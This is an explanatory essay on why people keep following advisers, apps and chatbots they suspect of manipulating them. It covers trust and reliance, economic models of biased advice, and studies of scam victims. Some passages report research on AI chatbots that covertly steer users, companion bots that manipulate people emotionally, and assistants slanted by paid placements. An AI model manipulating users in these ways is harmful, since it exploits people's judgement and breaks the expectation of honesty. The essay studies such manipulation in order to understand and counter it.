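# Why People Keep Relying on Systems They Suspect of Manipulating Them

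## What it means to rely on something one distrusts

People often keep using a product or following an adviser after they begin to suspect that they are being manipulated. For example, someone might send a second payment to an investment site despite doubts about the first. MITRE's *Failure to Launch*, a guide to how people react to AI, illustrates the contradictory views people hold about technology with someone who reads the news in a feed while believing that its owner designed it to hold attention. AI has widened the range of cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that many companies are beginning to put sponsored content into chatbot conversations, and that companion apps, in which a chatbot acts as a friend or partner, have tens of millions of users.

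The behaviour matters because many protections work by informing people. A warning, a label or a notice that the adviser earns a commission helps only if the person who reads it then acts differently. To ask why people often carry on as before, we first have to separate several things that people conflate in everyday speech.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

Relying on a person or system means acting on what it says or provides, whether or not one trusts it, that is, believes it to be competent, honest and well-meaning. Research on machines often takes this distinction between trust and reliance from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why operators rely too heavily on some automatic systems and refuse to use others. Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and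 the intention becomes behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude rather than a belief, but either way it comes before the act. Because circumstances also affect behaviour, operators may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. They may also keep using a machine they distrust.

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students of computer science and found both mismatches between trust and use. The students thought well of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help, for fear of looking incompetent. They thought poorly of chatbots but used them heavily. One student who called AI "terrible at math" added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Interviews with eight volunteers from one discipline can show that low trust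 and heavy use occur together, but not how often.

Philosophers also allow for reliance without trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites Richard Holton's view that relying on something to happen means planning on it happening, which people can do while doubting that it will. People rely on alarm clocks this way, and when one breaks they feel disappointed rather than betrayed, as they would if a friend broke a promise. Active distrust is harder to combine with reliance because it normally inclines people to withdraw. Even those who must rely on someone they distrust try to keep that person at a safe distance. It is therefore puzzling when users who distrust an app keep no distance from it and pay again or tell it more.

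Compliance is narrower than reliance: it means doing the particular thing the other side asked or recommended. A shopper can rely on an assistant to list the available phones but ignore the one it promotes, so a protection against manipulation may reduce compliance without changing reliance.

### Manipulation, persuasion and suspicion

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, honest or not. Manipulation is influence that hides its aim or exploits a weakness in judgement, instead of giving reasons the person can weigh. A salesman who uses a washing machine's energy label to work out the saving over ten years is persuading honestly, since the customer can check the sum. If he falsely says that another couple is coming back for the same machine at four o'clock, he is manipulating. He is also manipulating if he sighs that he has given up his lunch hour for this customer,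 even if that is true and his purpose is plain.

The sigh matters because many writers define manipulation as something hidden. A much-cited account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defines it as influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a study of an interface that exposes a chatbot's tactics, likewise defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Under a strict reading of such definitions, influence would stop counting as manipulation once the target saw it, which would leave almost nothing to study here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the standard reply that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, and people still call them manipulation. The same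 entry sorts most theories into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The two-part definition above is close to one that the philosopher Joel Rudinow reached in 1978, which defines manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. It does not explain why two such different things share a name, and the boundary of manipulation remains disputed. For example, dressing up for a job interview is an attempt at non-rational influence, but few people would call it manipulative.

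A person may also object to how an adviser works without expecting to end up worse off. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) separates process harm, the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, a change of belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interest. According to the paper, every manipulative attempt does process harm, but only some also do outcome harm. A user who sees that a fitness app is using her guilt to get her to run, but is glad to be running, has noticed process harm and found no outcome harm. Her reliance on the app needs a different explanation from the reliance of someone who expects to be cheated.

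A person is suspicious when they believe, without being certain, that the other side is trying to manipulate them. Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The construct of suspicion*, reviewed the word's use across several fields and described a state with three parts that occur together: uncertainty, extra thinking (such as looking for other explanations of something odd) and a perception of possible ill intent. They distinguish suspicion from distrust, which can trigger it. The degree of uncertainty matters because someone who puts the chance of a fraud at 30 per cent faces a different decision from someone who puts it at 95, although both might tell an interviewer that they "had a feeling".

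### Three situations under one description

"Distrusts it but uses it" describes people in quite different positions. Many distrust an industry or a technology in general. In the survey for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), only 11% of respondents found AI results very trustworthy. One respondent called AI helpful and a time saver but was "suspicious of the results", and may well have meant errors. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, codes unreliability and incompetence separately from dishonesty and malevolence, a distinction this subject requires. But its deception category includes "hallucination", the false statements that a model generates without anyone intending to mislead. Figures for distrust of AI therefore mix fear of mistakes with fear of manipulation, and only the latter is suspicion in the sense above.

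People can also use a system they generally distrust without being inconsistent, because trust is specific to particular tasks. A reader who opens a newsfeed every morning can trust it to be fast but distrust its choice of stories.

A person can suspect one piece of advice without distrusting its source, as when a customer thinks her bank is sound but suspects that its chatbot recommended a credit card because of the fees. Questionnaires about trust are poorly suited to such a case because they measure a general attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as accepting or rejecting its advice case by case. Either can change without the other. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of risk messages for people who ask chatbots about their health, cites earlier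 experiments in which the difficulty of the task changed reliance but not trust. It also warns that lowering trust may drive people to avoid a system entirely without improving their choices about individual answers.

Other people have been told outright about the manipulation. Their bank has called to warn them, their adviser has admitted to earning a commission, or a label under a message identifies the tactic. If they carry on, lack of information cannot be the reason, but disbelief still can. For example, a customer may hear the fraud team's warning but think the call itself is the scam.

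### Where protection can fail

Suppose a man asks a chat assistant which phone contract to take, and one network pays the assistant's maker for every customer the assistant sends. To protect himself, he would ordinarily have to take four steps. First, he has to notice the influence, perhaps because every answer recommends the same network. Second, he has to judge it harmful, which he may not do if he assumes that all such services take commissions and that the contracts are much alike. Third, he has to decide against the advice, but he may follow it even if he thinks it is slanted, because comparing forty tariffs himself would take an evening. Finally, he has to leave, by closing the conversation or cancelling the contract. Even if he has firmly decided to, he may not manage it if the cancellation line keeps him waiting or he goes back the next day.

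A remedy aimed at one step does little for a failure at another. A label helps people notice a bias, an explanation of how the bias harms them helps them judge it, and a simple way to cancel helps them leave. Lorrie Cranor made the general case for this sort of analysis in computer security. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* starts from the observation that people often fail at the security tasks that systems leave to them, and offers designers a framework for dealing with those failures. Smith and colleagues argue that anyone who tests a defence against manipulation should measure recognition, loss of trust, change of belief or behaviour, resistance and departure as separate outcomes, along with whether the system stops manipulating.

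They also point out that people do not always take the steps in order. A user may reject the advice because it does not suit his circumstances, without ever identifying the manipulation, while another may recognise the manipulation and still follow the advice.

The steps distinguish three conditions that lead to the same behaviour. Someone who has not noticed the manipulation has failed at the first step, and better detection might help him. Someone who has noticed and stays has either failed at a later step or made a choice he would defend. Finally, someone can be influenced despite noticing. The man may reject the network's contract but still believe, because of the assistant, that unlimited data is worth paying for. Closing the window for good does not undo that influence.

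### The candidate explanations

Eight explanations recur for why people rely on what they suspect.

- A gamble worth taking: the person thinks the offer may well be a trick, but the possible gain is large enough, or the stake small enough, to justify the risk.
- Useful despite the bias: the advice leans towards the adviser's interest and still contains something the person can use after allowing for the lean.
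- Social obligation: to refuse or to leave would feel rude, or would amount to an accusation.
- Commitment to past steps: having already paid, confided or defended the choice to others, the person goes on in order not to admit a mistake.
- Attachment: the person has grown fond of the other side and would lose its company by leaving.
- Influence that survives discounting: the person sees through the message, makes a deduction for it, and ends up moved all the same.
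- Weak self-control: on reflection the person would rather stop, and when the moment comes does not.
- No good alternative: everything else is worse, costs more or is shut at that hour.

Some of these reasons can apply even when the other side is software. In an experiment reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), many participants kept answering a chatbot out of politeness even when they felt manipulated. The student stuck at 2 AM had no good alternative. Several reasons can also apply to one person at once. Another of Pal and colleagues' students, who liked being able to check things without being judged, said "I use it way more than I probably should", which sounds like weak self-control with some social discomfort behind it.

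The explanations differ in what should change the person's behaviour. A decent substitute should draw away someone who had no good alternative but do little for someone attached to the system. A tool for locking oneself out would appeal to a person with weak self-control. Someone taking a calculated gamble would have no use for it, but should stop on seeing proof that the odds are hopeless. Such proof may make things worse for someone committed to their past choices, because they then have more to admit. A person who gambles knowingly, or who uses biased advice and allows for the bias, may be acting sensibly, and a protection that forces them out does some harm.

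### What interviews, records and experiments can show

Interviews are the most direct source for people's reasons, including ones that leave no other trace, such as a scam victim's wish to hide the decision from relatives. But people give these reasons in hindsight, and someone who knows he lost money may remember a vague unease as a clear suspicion, or the reverse. People also have limited insight into what moved them, and some prefer to give a flattering answer. Interviews reveal almost none of the influence that remains after people discount a message, because someone who knew exactly how far the message had moved him could correct for it.

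Records of payments, clicks and conversations show what people did, often on a scale interviews cannot match, but not why they did it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to label users' replies to 489,283 chatbot answers. Of the replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. The rest were counted as accepting, which means only that the user proceeded without visible objection. Users who thought an answer was slanted but simply asked their next question are therefore counted as accepting it. The paper also excluded answers that received no reply, as its method required, so it misses the reactions of people who gave up in disgust at that point, which matter to a study of why people stay.

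Experiments can establish causes because researchers randomly assign who meets the manipulative version, but the setting is artificial. Akbulut and colleagues, who tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 participants, say that inflicting real harm on people for research is indefensible, so the stakes in such work stay low. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect weaker effects outside the laboratory, where mistakes have more serious consequences and people hear competing views. They also report that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways tend to find it more persuasive, which a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot would miss. Leaving is the hardest step to study experimentally. Smith and colleagues gave each participant a fixed topic and a minimum of seven turns with a chatbot that was steering them, and acknowledge that this design could not capture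 whether, when or why a person would have walked away.

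## The theory of when following a biased adviser makes sense

To an economist, whether it is rational to follow an adviser you suspect depends on what you believe and what else you could do. In economic models, a rational person chooses whatever gives the best result on average, judged by that person's own beliefs and wishes. The choice can still turn out badly, and the beliefs behind it can be foolish. By this standard, suspicion is a reason to stop only if stopping would leave the person better off, and sometimes it would not.

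### A gamble on a probable scam

Suppose a woman reads in a letter that she has won £50,000 and must pay a £20 fee to release the money. If p is the probability that the offer is real, her average gain from paying is p × £50,000 − £20, so she breaks even when p is 20/50,000, or 0.04%. If she is 99.9% sure that the letter is a scam, the remaining 0.1% chance is worth £50 on average, £30 more than the fee, so by her own estimate she should pay. Some scam victims have described their decision as a gamble much like this one.

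By the same calculation, a warning can raise her suspicion without changing what she does. If a call from her bank takes it from 90% to 99%, her expected profit falls from £4,980 to £480, so paying still looks worthwhile. The call would deter her only if it raised her suspicion above 99.96%, and hardly anyone can tell that from 99.9%.

Her mistake is the 0.1% figure. Someone who says "99.9% sure" usually means "almost certain" and has not counted real and fake letters. The true chance that a stranger who asks for a fee will hand over £50,000 is close to zero. If one such letter in a million were genuine, she would be paying £20 for an expected return of 5p.

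She also treats the chance that the prize is real as fixed, although it should depend on the prize's size. A fraudster can promise any sum for free, whereas a genuine promoter has to pay it. Suppose genuine prizes become a hundred times rarer with each tenfold rise in value, while fraudsters promise large and small sums equally often. A prize ten times larger is then about a hundred times less likely to be real, so the offer is worth a tenth as much. The fee is also evidence of fraud, because a promoter who really held £50,000 for her could deduct the £20 from it. If her 0.1% estimate did not already account for the fee, and she thought a genuine promoter was a hundred times less likely than a fraudster to ask for money first, the estimate would fall to about 0.001% and her chance at the prize would be worth 50p.

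She can make the same error again. When the prize fails to arrive and a second letter asks for another £20 to cover tax, she should lower her estimate again. If she keeps it at 0.1%, the second payment and every later one will look as good as the first.

### Useful advice from a biased expert

The prize letter offers her almost nothing, but many biased advisers know things that their customers need. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much of that knowledge can reach a listener. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, works through a standard version of the model in which both sides know about the conflict of interest and the adviser faces no direct penalty for lying.

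Suppose the man who wanted a phone contract goes to a shop instead of asking a chat assistant. The tariffs run from 0, the smallest, to 1, the largest. Only the salesman can tell which tariff suits the customer, who thinks every point on the scale is equally likely. The customer's loss is the square of the distance between the tariff he buys and the one that suits him. The salesman's loss is the square of the distance between the tariff the customer buys and a target that is always 0.1 above the one that suits the customer. This gap of 0.1 is the salesman's bias, and it exists because larger tariffs earn him more commission.

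Exact advice cannot work in this shop. If the customer believed exact figures, the salesman would add 0.1 to each of them. A customer who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the salesman would add 0.2, and so on until the figures meant nothing. Vague advice works better because the salesman can no longer exaggerate by a little. If he can say only "small" or "large", a lie changes the customer's belief by a lot, often by more than the salesman wants.

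Let c be the point at which he switches from "small" to "large". A customer who hears "small" buys the middle of the lower range, c/2, and one who hears "large" buys the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. The salesman will stick to the switching point only if a customer exactly at c leaves him indifferent between the two words. His own target for that customer, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two purchases:

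c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

The solution is c = 0.3, so the customer buys either 0.15 or 0.65. The salesman has no reason to lie. If a customer's right tariff is 0.25, for example, the salesman would like to sell him 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "small".

Without advice, the customer would buy 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average. With the salesman's advice, he loses 0.031, or 63% less. He knows the salesman is trying to steer him, allows for it, and still gains by listening. He learns most when the advice runs against the salesman's interest, since "small" narrows the possibilities to a range 0.3 wide and "large" only to one 0.7 wide.

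For a bias of b, the switching point is ½ − 2b, which reaches zero when b is 0.25. With a bias that large, the salesman would rather sell a middling tariff even to someone who needs the smallest, so he says "large" to everyone and the customer learns nothing. A smaller bias allows more detailed advice. With a bias of 0.05, the salesman can credibly use three words, and the customer's average loss falls to 0.016.

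Crawford and Sobel proved that under much more general assumptions, too, the adviser reveals only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected incorrect statements in the proof, and the theorem stands. But the theorem does not guarantee that the customer will learn anything. If he ignores everything the salesman says, the salesman has no reason to choose his words carefully, and then the customer is right to ignore him. Wolitzky points out that every model of this type has such an outcome.

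Wariness also leaves the customer worse off. Suppose he buys whatever the salesman names, and the salesman knows he will. The salesman will then name a tariff 0.1 too large, or the largest in the shop if that is nearer, and the customer will lose about 0.009 on average. He does better this way than by discounting the advice, because his choice then draws on the salesman's exact knowledge and is at most 0.1 too large. The table extends the calculation to other biases. A customer who ignores the salesman loses 0.083 on average, whatever the bias.

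| Salesman's bias | Words that can carry distinct meanings | Average loss if the customer allows for the bias | Average loss if he obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.117 |

Following a biased salesman's advice without question is worse than ignoring it only once the bias reaches about a third of the whole scale. People who use a slightly slanted service without much thought therefore have a better justification than they might give. They still risk doing worse than they would with no advice, a risk that customers who correctly allow for the bias avoid.

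An adviser can also be biased on one question and reliable on another. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller wants a customer to buy either of two products. The seller knows what each product is worth to the customer, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She knows only what keeping her money is worth, which also lies somewhere between 0 and 1. His advice to buy is worthless to her because he would give it whatever the products were worth to her. But he does not care which product she buys, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. If he tells her which is better, she buys with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and her expected benefit rises from 0.625 to 0.722. A shopper may therefore be right to distrust an assistant on whether she needs a new phone but follow its advice on which model to get.

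The example works only if the seller doesn't care at all which of the two products the customer buys. Wolitzky warns that even a slight preference might determine what the seller says. If one network pays him for every customer and the others pay nothing, his comparison of the networks will be slanted.

Doing some research first should help the customer, but it also changes how the adviser behaves. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) modelled a listener who has some imperfect information of her own and found that the adviser might reveal less to her. A shopper who has read a few reviews, for example, may get vaguer advice at the counter.

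### Obeying without gaining anything

The phone customer follows biased advice because it helps him. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who also knowingly follows a biased source, a prosecutor, but gains nothing from it. She wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while he wants a conviction either way. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

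The investigation that serves the prosecutor best points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the result is "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 innocent ones. When the judge sees that result, she knows that the chance of guilt is 50%. Convicting and acquitting are then equally good to her, and the model assumes that she convicts. (If she acquitted in such ties, the prosecutor could tip the balance by designing the investigation to clear slightly more of the innocent.) She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

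She reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Without any evidence, she would have acquitted everyone and also been right 70% of the time. The evidence gains the prosecutor 60 convictions, half of them wrongful, but does not make her verdicts more accurate overall.

The prosecutor has not lied, and the judge understands his aim and method, so by the definitions used here he is persuading her, not manipulating her. Telling her about his motives would change nothing because she already knows them, but independent evidence would help. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that even a small amount of additional information would make her better off, because a "guilty" result leaves her exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

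She could also protect herself better by committing in advance to acquit anyone whose guilt was less than certain, rather than deciding sensibly case by case. The prosecutor's best response would then be an investigation that fully revealed who was guilty. He would get his 30 deserved convictions, and she would be right every time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the same reasoning to a firm designing a free trial. The firm's best trial divides people into those who learn for certain that the product is not for them and those who become just keen enough to buy. On average, the buyers end up no better off than if they had kept their money. Similarly, a car salesman might truthfully tell some customers that a model is wrong for them, because the credibility he earns raises what the others will pay. So when a shopping assistant occasionally advises against a purchase, its users have less reason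 to feel reassured than it seems.

The prosecutor's power over the judge comes from his duty to report honestly. If he could say anything without penalty, he would call every defendant guilty, and she would ignore him. Wolitzky thinks it is often inappropriate to assume that a persuader is bound in this way, but the assumption does give an upper limit on the persuader's influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication would serve the persuader better, so a judge with these beliefs and aims who convicts more than 60% of defendants is making a mistake. Persuasion also cannot leave a judge who reasons correctly worse off on average than silence would. They conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in real life, limited rationality may be part of the reason. Researchers can look for such harm by comparing people who received biased advice with people who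 received none.

### When vigilance costs more than fraud

All the people described so far have thought about the other side's motives, which takes time. Herley argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that computer users are often right to ignore security advice because following it burdens them more than the attacks would.

His main example was phishing, in which a criminal imitates a trusted organisation to get someone's password. He and a colleague had estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. Someone on the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour earned that in under three minutes, so even advice that prevented all phishing would not have been worth three minutes a year of an average user's time. The benefit was smaller still because most banks refunded their customers.

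Victims also lose time. Herley took 0.37% as the share of users who fell for phishing each year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the consequences. That averages 2.22 minutes a year across all users. A user who spent one minute a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much. Valuing people's time at twice the minimum wage, Herley calculated that the clean-up cost the whole population $96 million a year and that the checking would cost $15.9 billion.

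He was also sceptical of browser warnings about a site's certificate, the digital document meant to prove the site's identity. As far as he could tell, nobody had ever avoided harm because of one. Users had seen these warnings on legitimate sites with expired or faulty certificates and had learned to click past them.

Herley accepted that much of the advice had some benefit, but objected that those who gave it treated users' time as free. His figures are averages from 2009, and they describe an attack that cost its victims little. At the same victim rate, a minute a day spent following advice would break even if it spared each victim a loss of roughly 1,640 hours, or about $24,000 at his hourly rate. Someone who loses their savings to a fake investment site and gets no refund can easily lose that much.

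The argument also applies to people with no reason for suspicion. Once a user thinks there is a one in ten chance that a page is fake, ten hours of clean-up becomes an expected loss of one hour, so a minute's check is clearly worth it. Herley's sums are therefore better at explaining why people fail to notice manipulation than at justifying their decision to carry on once they have noticed it. Carrying on is easier to justify when checking takes a long time. The man with the phone contract can reasonably accept a slanted recommendation that costs him £15 if it saves him an evening of comparing tariffs.

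### Where the assumptions fail

The phone customer benefited from the salesman's advice because he knew the bias was 0.1. Suppose a new bonus scheme has raised it to 0.4 without the customer knowing. He still buys 0.65 when he hears "large", and the salesman now says "large" to everyone. The customer's average loss rises to 0.106, more than the 0.083 he would have lost by ignoring the advice. His allowance for the bias probably reassures him, but it is now too small.

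Uncertainty about the bias also harms honest advisers. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes Morgan and Stocken's variation on Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the listener does not know whether the adviser is biased. An adviser who shares the listener's interests can convey only low values exactly. In the shop, a recommendation to buy a large tariff sounds the same from an honest salesman as from one on commission.

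The listener also has to work out how the other side chooses what to say. The judge can do this because she sees how the prosecutor set up the investigation. A person using a chat assistant usually sees the recommendation but not the rule that produced it. If the judge convicted whenever the result was "guilty", without considering how the investigation produced it, the prosecutor could choose an investigation that returns "guilty" for everybody. She would then convict all 100 defendants and be right about 30 of them, even though he reported the results truthfully. Other economists have modeled credulous listeners, and Blume and colleagues note that deception and inflated language play an important role in one such model.

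Finally, these models assume the listener can ignore the adviser without losing anything, which is why a well-informed, rational listener never does worse than with no advice. Leaving a real service can involve switching costs, which researchers have tried to measure for social media platforms. Suppose an assistant's slanted recommendations cost a user £3 a month, and he values the effort of moving his records and habits to another service at £60. If he expects to need an assistant for only one more year, he loses £36 by staying and £60 by leaving, so he is right to stay even if he is certain about the slant. The company could slant its recommendations until they cost him nearly £5 a month without giving him a reason to leave.

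## What scam victims say about their own suspicions

Some scam victims say they thought an offer was almost certainly fake but still saw a reason to pay. The fullest account of their reasoning is *The psychology of scams* (2009), which psychologists at the University of Exeter prepared for the Office of Fair Trading, a former British consumer protection agency. It covers scams that fraudsters send to large numbers of strangers, such as bogus lotteries, miracle cures and racing tips.

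The psychologists carried out four studies. First, they interviewed 30 people, 25 of whom had lost money. Second, they used software to count the words and ideas in 583 scam letters, emails and web pages, and found that fraudsters relied most on an official appearance and the promise of a large reward. Third, they collected 219 usable questionnaires about how people felt about a scam they had received, from university volunteers and households in two Somerset towns. Finally, they posted 10,000 copies of an invented prize-draw letter and asked recipients for their reactions.

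### Betting on an offer that looks wrong

One man told the interviewers that he had sent £12 to claim a prize of more than £5,800 "even though I know this is not going to happen". He called it "quite a small risk", and a gamble at those stakes breaks even if the chance of winning is about 1 in 480. Another person reasoned that they would only have spent the money on something else. A third was afraid of throwing away a real prize and never finding out, so paying the fee also spared this person from wondering "should I have had that money?"

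The psychologists concluded that some victims saw that something was wrong but took a long-odds gamble anyway. But not everyone who pays despite having doubts is gambling. One woman threw away most scam letters but occasionally answered one that looked different, while telling herself "you know you're a fool, it's only rubbish again". Her account sounds more like weak self-control than a calculated risk.

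Other victims thought they could get their money back if their doubts proved right. One decided it would not matter if the deal went wrong because "I've got their address, I've got the telephone number". Another planned to sue, then discovered that "I've got nobody to take to Court". A person who expects a refund can be realistic about the chance of fraud but still underestimate how much money they could lose.

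The mock mailing gives some reason to doubt that prize size mattered as much as victims say. The psychologists wrote eight versions of the letter, varying the prize, the official markings and the emotional appeal. Half the envelopes showed at once that the mailing was research. The other half showed the mock scam first, and recipients found the explanation only if they opened it. Among people who knew from the start, a larger prize raised the stated intention to respond, mainly among those who had answered a scam before. Prize size had no overall effect among those who saw the mock scam first.

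On calm reflection, people may therefore believe that a big prize would tempt them, although other things catch their attention when a letter arrives. Victims also reflect calmly in interviews, so they may overstate how much the prize influenced them. The experiment cannot settle this, because everyone who filled in the questionnaire had already found the explanation, nobody could send money, and fewer than one in ten recipients returned a usable reply.

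Past behaviour made the biggest difference. About 15.5% of those who replied said they had responded to a scam before, and these people were more inclined to do so again. From this and similar figures, the psychologists estimated that 10% to 20% of the population is especially vulnerable. That range is rough because half the addresses came from a list of people who had entered postal lotteries, and someone who once answered a scam is not necessarily vulnerable for life.

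Earlier research for the Office of Fair Trading gives better evidence that some people are at higher risk. It put a victim's chance of falling for another scam within a year at 30%, compared with about 6.5% for all adults. Part of that gap may arise because fraudsters put victims' names on "suckers lists" and approach them more often.

In the questionnaires, victims reported making more effort to understand the offer than non-victims did, so they do not seem to pay because they think too little. The psychologists' explanation is that many non-victims throw scam letters away almost unread, while victims get drawn in. On this account, the extra thought results from engaging with the offer and need not have caused the loss. The comparison included only about a dozen victims in each of the two groups surveyed.

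Several interviewees also knew the field in which they lost money, such as share dealing, and this made them overconfident. The psychologists therefore advised against telling people to read scam letters more carefully. They preferred to teach people to recognise a scam at a glance. Some people think of a scam as a lottery, and the psychologists wanted to tell them that nobody ever wins.

### Keeping it from the family

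Many of the Exeter interviewees told nobody that they were thinking of responding to the scam. One woman expected her husband to call her a damn fool and "didn't want him sticking his oar in". The psychologists suspected that such people partly knew the decision was unwise and feared that someone else would confirm it. This secrecy is some of their best evidence that victims were suspicious at the time, because it is something victims did, and a woman who was sure of her prize would have had less reason to hide it.

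But victims also keep secrets for reasons other than suspicion. *The Psychology of Scams* draws on interviews that the British consumer organisation Which? commissioned in 2022 with 20 people who had each sent at least £500 to a fraudster by bank transfer. Aliyah, a student, sent her sister out of the room because a man posing as a bank employee told her the matter was private. Remi believed that only ten people could join his investment, so he saw no point in telling friends. Francesca hid an online romance because she was ashamed of dating online and thought her family would consider her desperate.

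For *Exposed to Scams* (2019), DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer body. Among those who had engaged with the fraudster, people were more likely to lose money if they chose not to discuss the offer with anyone or had nobody to discuss it with. Talking may well have saved some of the others from losing money, although people who already doubted an offer may also have been more willing to ask for a second opinion.

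### The people who stopped

The same survey is the main source on people who start dealing with a fraudster and then withdraw. The Better Business Bureau's research institute ran it with a Stanford University centre and the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education body. Of the respondents, 47% had not engaged with the fraudster, 30% had engaged without losing money and 23% had lost money.

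DeLiema and colleagues asked the people who had engaged with a scam but lost nothing what had protected them. Most (71%) said they had felt that something was not right, while only 26% said they had researched the offer and 16% said they had checked the background of the person behind it.

That does not show that unease usually stops people. The researchers reasonably did not put the question to people who had lost money, since nothing had protected them. If 71% of those people had also felt that something was wrong, the feeling would have made no difference to whether people lost money. Some respondents did carry on despite their unease. One wrote, "I suspected it was a scam very early on", and admitted ignoring the instinct. When asked what would have helped, respondents who had continued despite their suspicions mentioned looking up the seller, talking to someone first and "not being distracted".

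Knowing about the particular scam appears to help more than a vague doubt does. Among people who had already heard of the scam they encountered, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of those who had not. Someone who recognises the script can be nearly certain it is a scam, while someone with a vague doubt still has to decide how much weight to give it. Intervention may also help. A fifth of those who engaged with a scam said an organisation, such as a bank or money-transfer firm, had tried to step in, and 51% of this group avoided a loss.

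People who lost money were also more likely than those who escaped to say they had felt under time pressure, feared missing an opportunity or wanted to please the person they were dealing with. A wish to please can keep someone in a conversation after they have begun to doubt it.

The FINRA Foundation and its partners (2021) looked for deeper causes in long interviews with 17 people, ten of whom had lost money. They described four "mental frames", or habitual views of the world, that might lead people to overlook warning signs. The frames concerned obedience to authority, how people get rich, whether asking questions looks stupid, and whether the world is just. For example, someone who thinks questions reveal ignorance might have doubts but not voice them.

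*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) then tested these ideas on 3,087 American adults, and only one of its four predictions held. Among people who most strongly believed that one person's gain is another's loss, 25% reported losing money to a scam in the past year, compared with 14% of those who believed it least. Adjusting for demographic differences narrowed the gap to 21% versus 14%. The researchers also expected people who think the world is just to be more vulnerable, but found higher losses among people who think it is unfair.

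The researchers acknowledge that losing money to a fraudster could itself make the world look unfair. They suggest that people who prefer clear-cut answers may explain away a warning sign to avoid uncertainty. That would account for some suspicious victims, but the survey measured beliefs and losses, not what people noticed during a scam. Its results are also a reason to be cautious about the Exeter interviews, which are just as small and have not had a comparable test.

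### How one payment leads to another

Modic's doctoral thesis at Exeter, *Willing to be scammed* (2012), divides compliance with internet scams into three stages: finding the offer plausible, responding to it and losing something by it. The stages are separate because someone can reply to an offer without believing it, and can reply without paying. Modic also developed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, which measures the influence of authority, the influence of other people, self-control and the need to be consistent.

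Modic used the questionnaire in two studies. In both, people with a stronger need for consistency were more likely to have responded to scams. No other link between a trait and a stage appeared in both studies. He considered weak self-control the best predictor overall, but it predicted losing money in one study and responding in the other. In a later experiment with 180 people, he gave some of them a task meant to exhaust their self-control, then showed them a fraudulent auction. The task made them no more likely to say they would buy.

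The need for consistency matters because many scammers ask for a series of small steps, the first of which may cost nothing. One Exeter interviewee would have rejected a cold call, but had signed up for a scheme and then phoned with questions for two or three months, which somebody always answered. Sometimes the fraudster pays first. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, interviewed 71 victims in the Chinese city of Chongqing, one of whom had received payments of ¥60.5, ¥390 and ¥365.47 (about $120 in all). Katie, in the Which? study, lent £200 to a man she had met online and got it back. He then asked for sums totalling £4,000. A repaid loan is normally good evidence of honesty, so it could reasonably have made her less suspicious when she should have become more so.

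The fraudsters in Chongqing then introduced an obstacle. They told people that a loan was "frozen" until they transferred more money, or that they had failed a paid task and now owed ¥7,300. Huang and colleagues describe this as a shift from expected gain to threatened loss. Quitting had meant giving up only a hoped-for gain, but now it seemed to mean losing real money. Some interviewees said they continued even after contradictions began to appear in the story.

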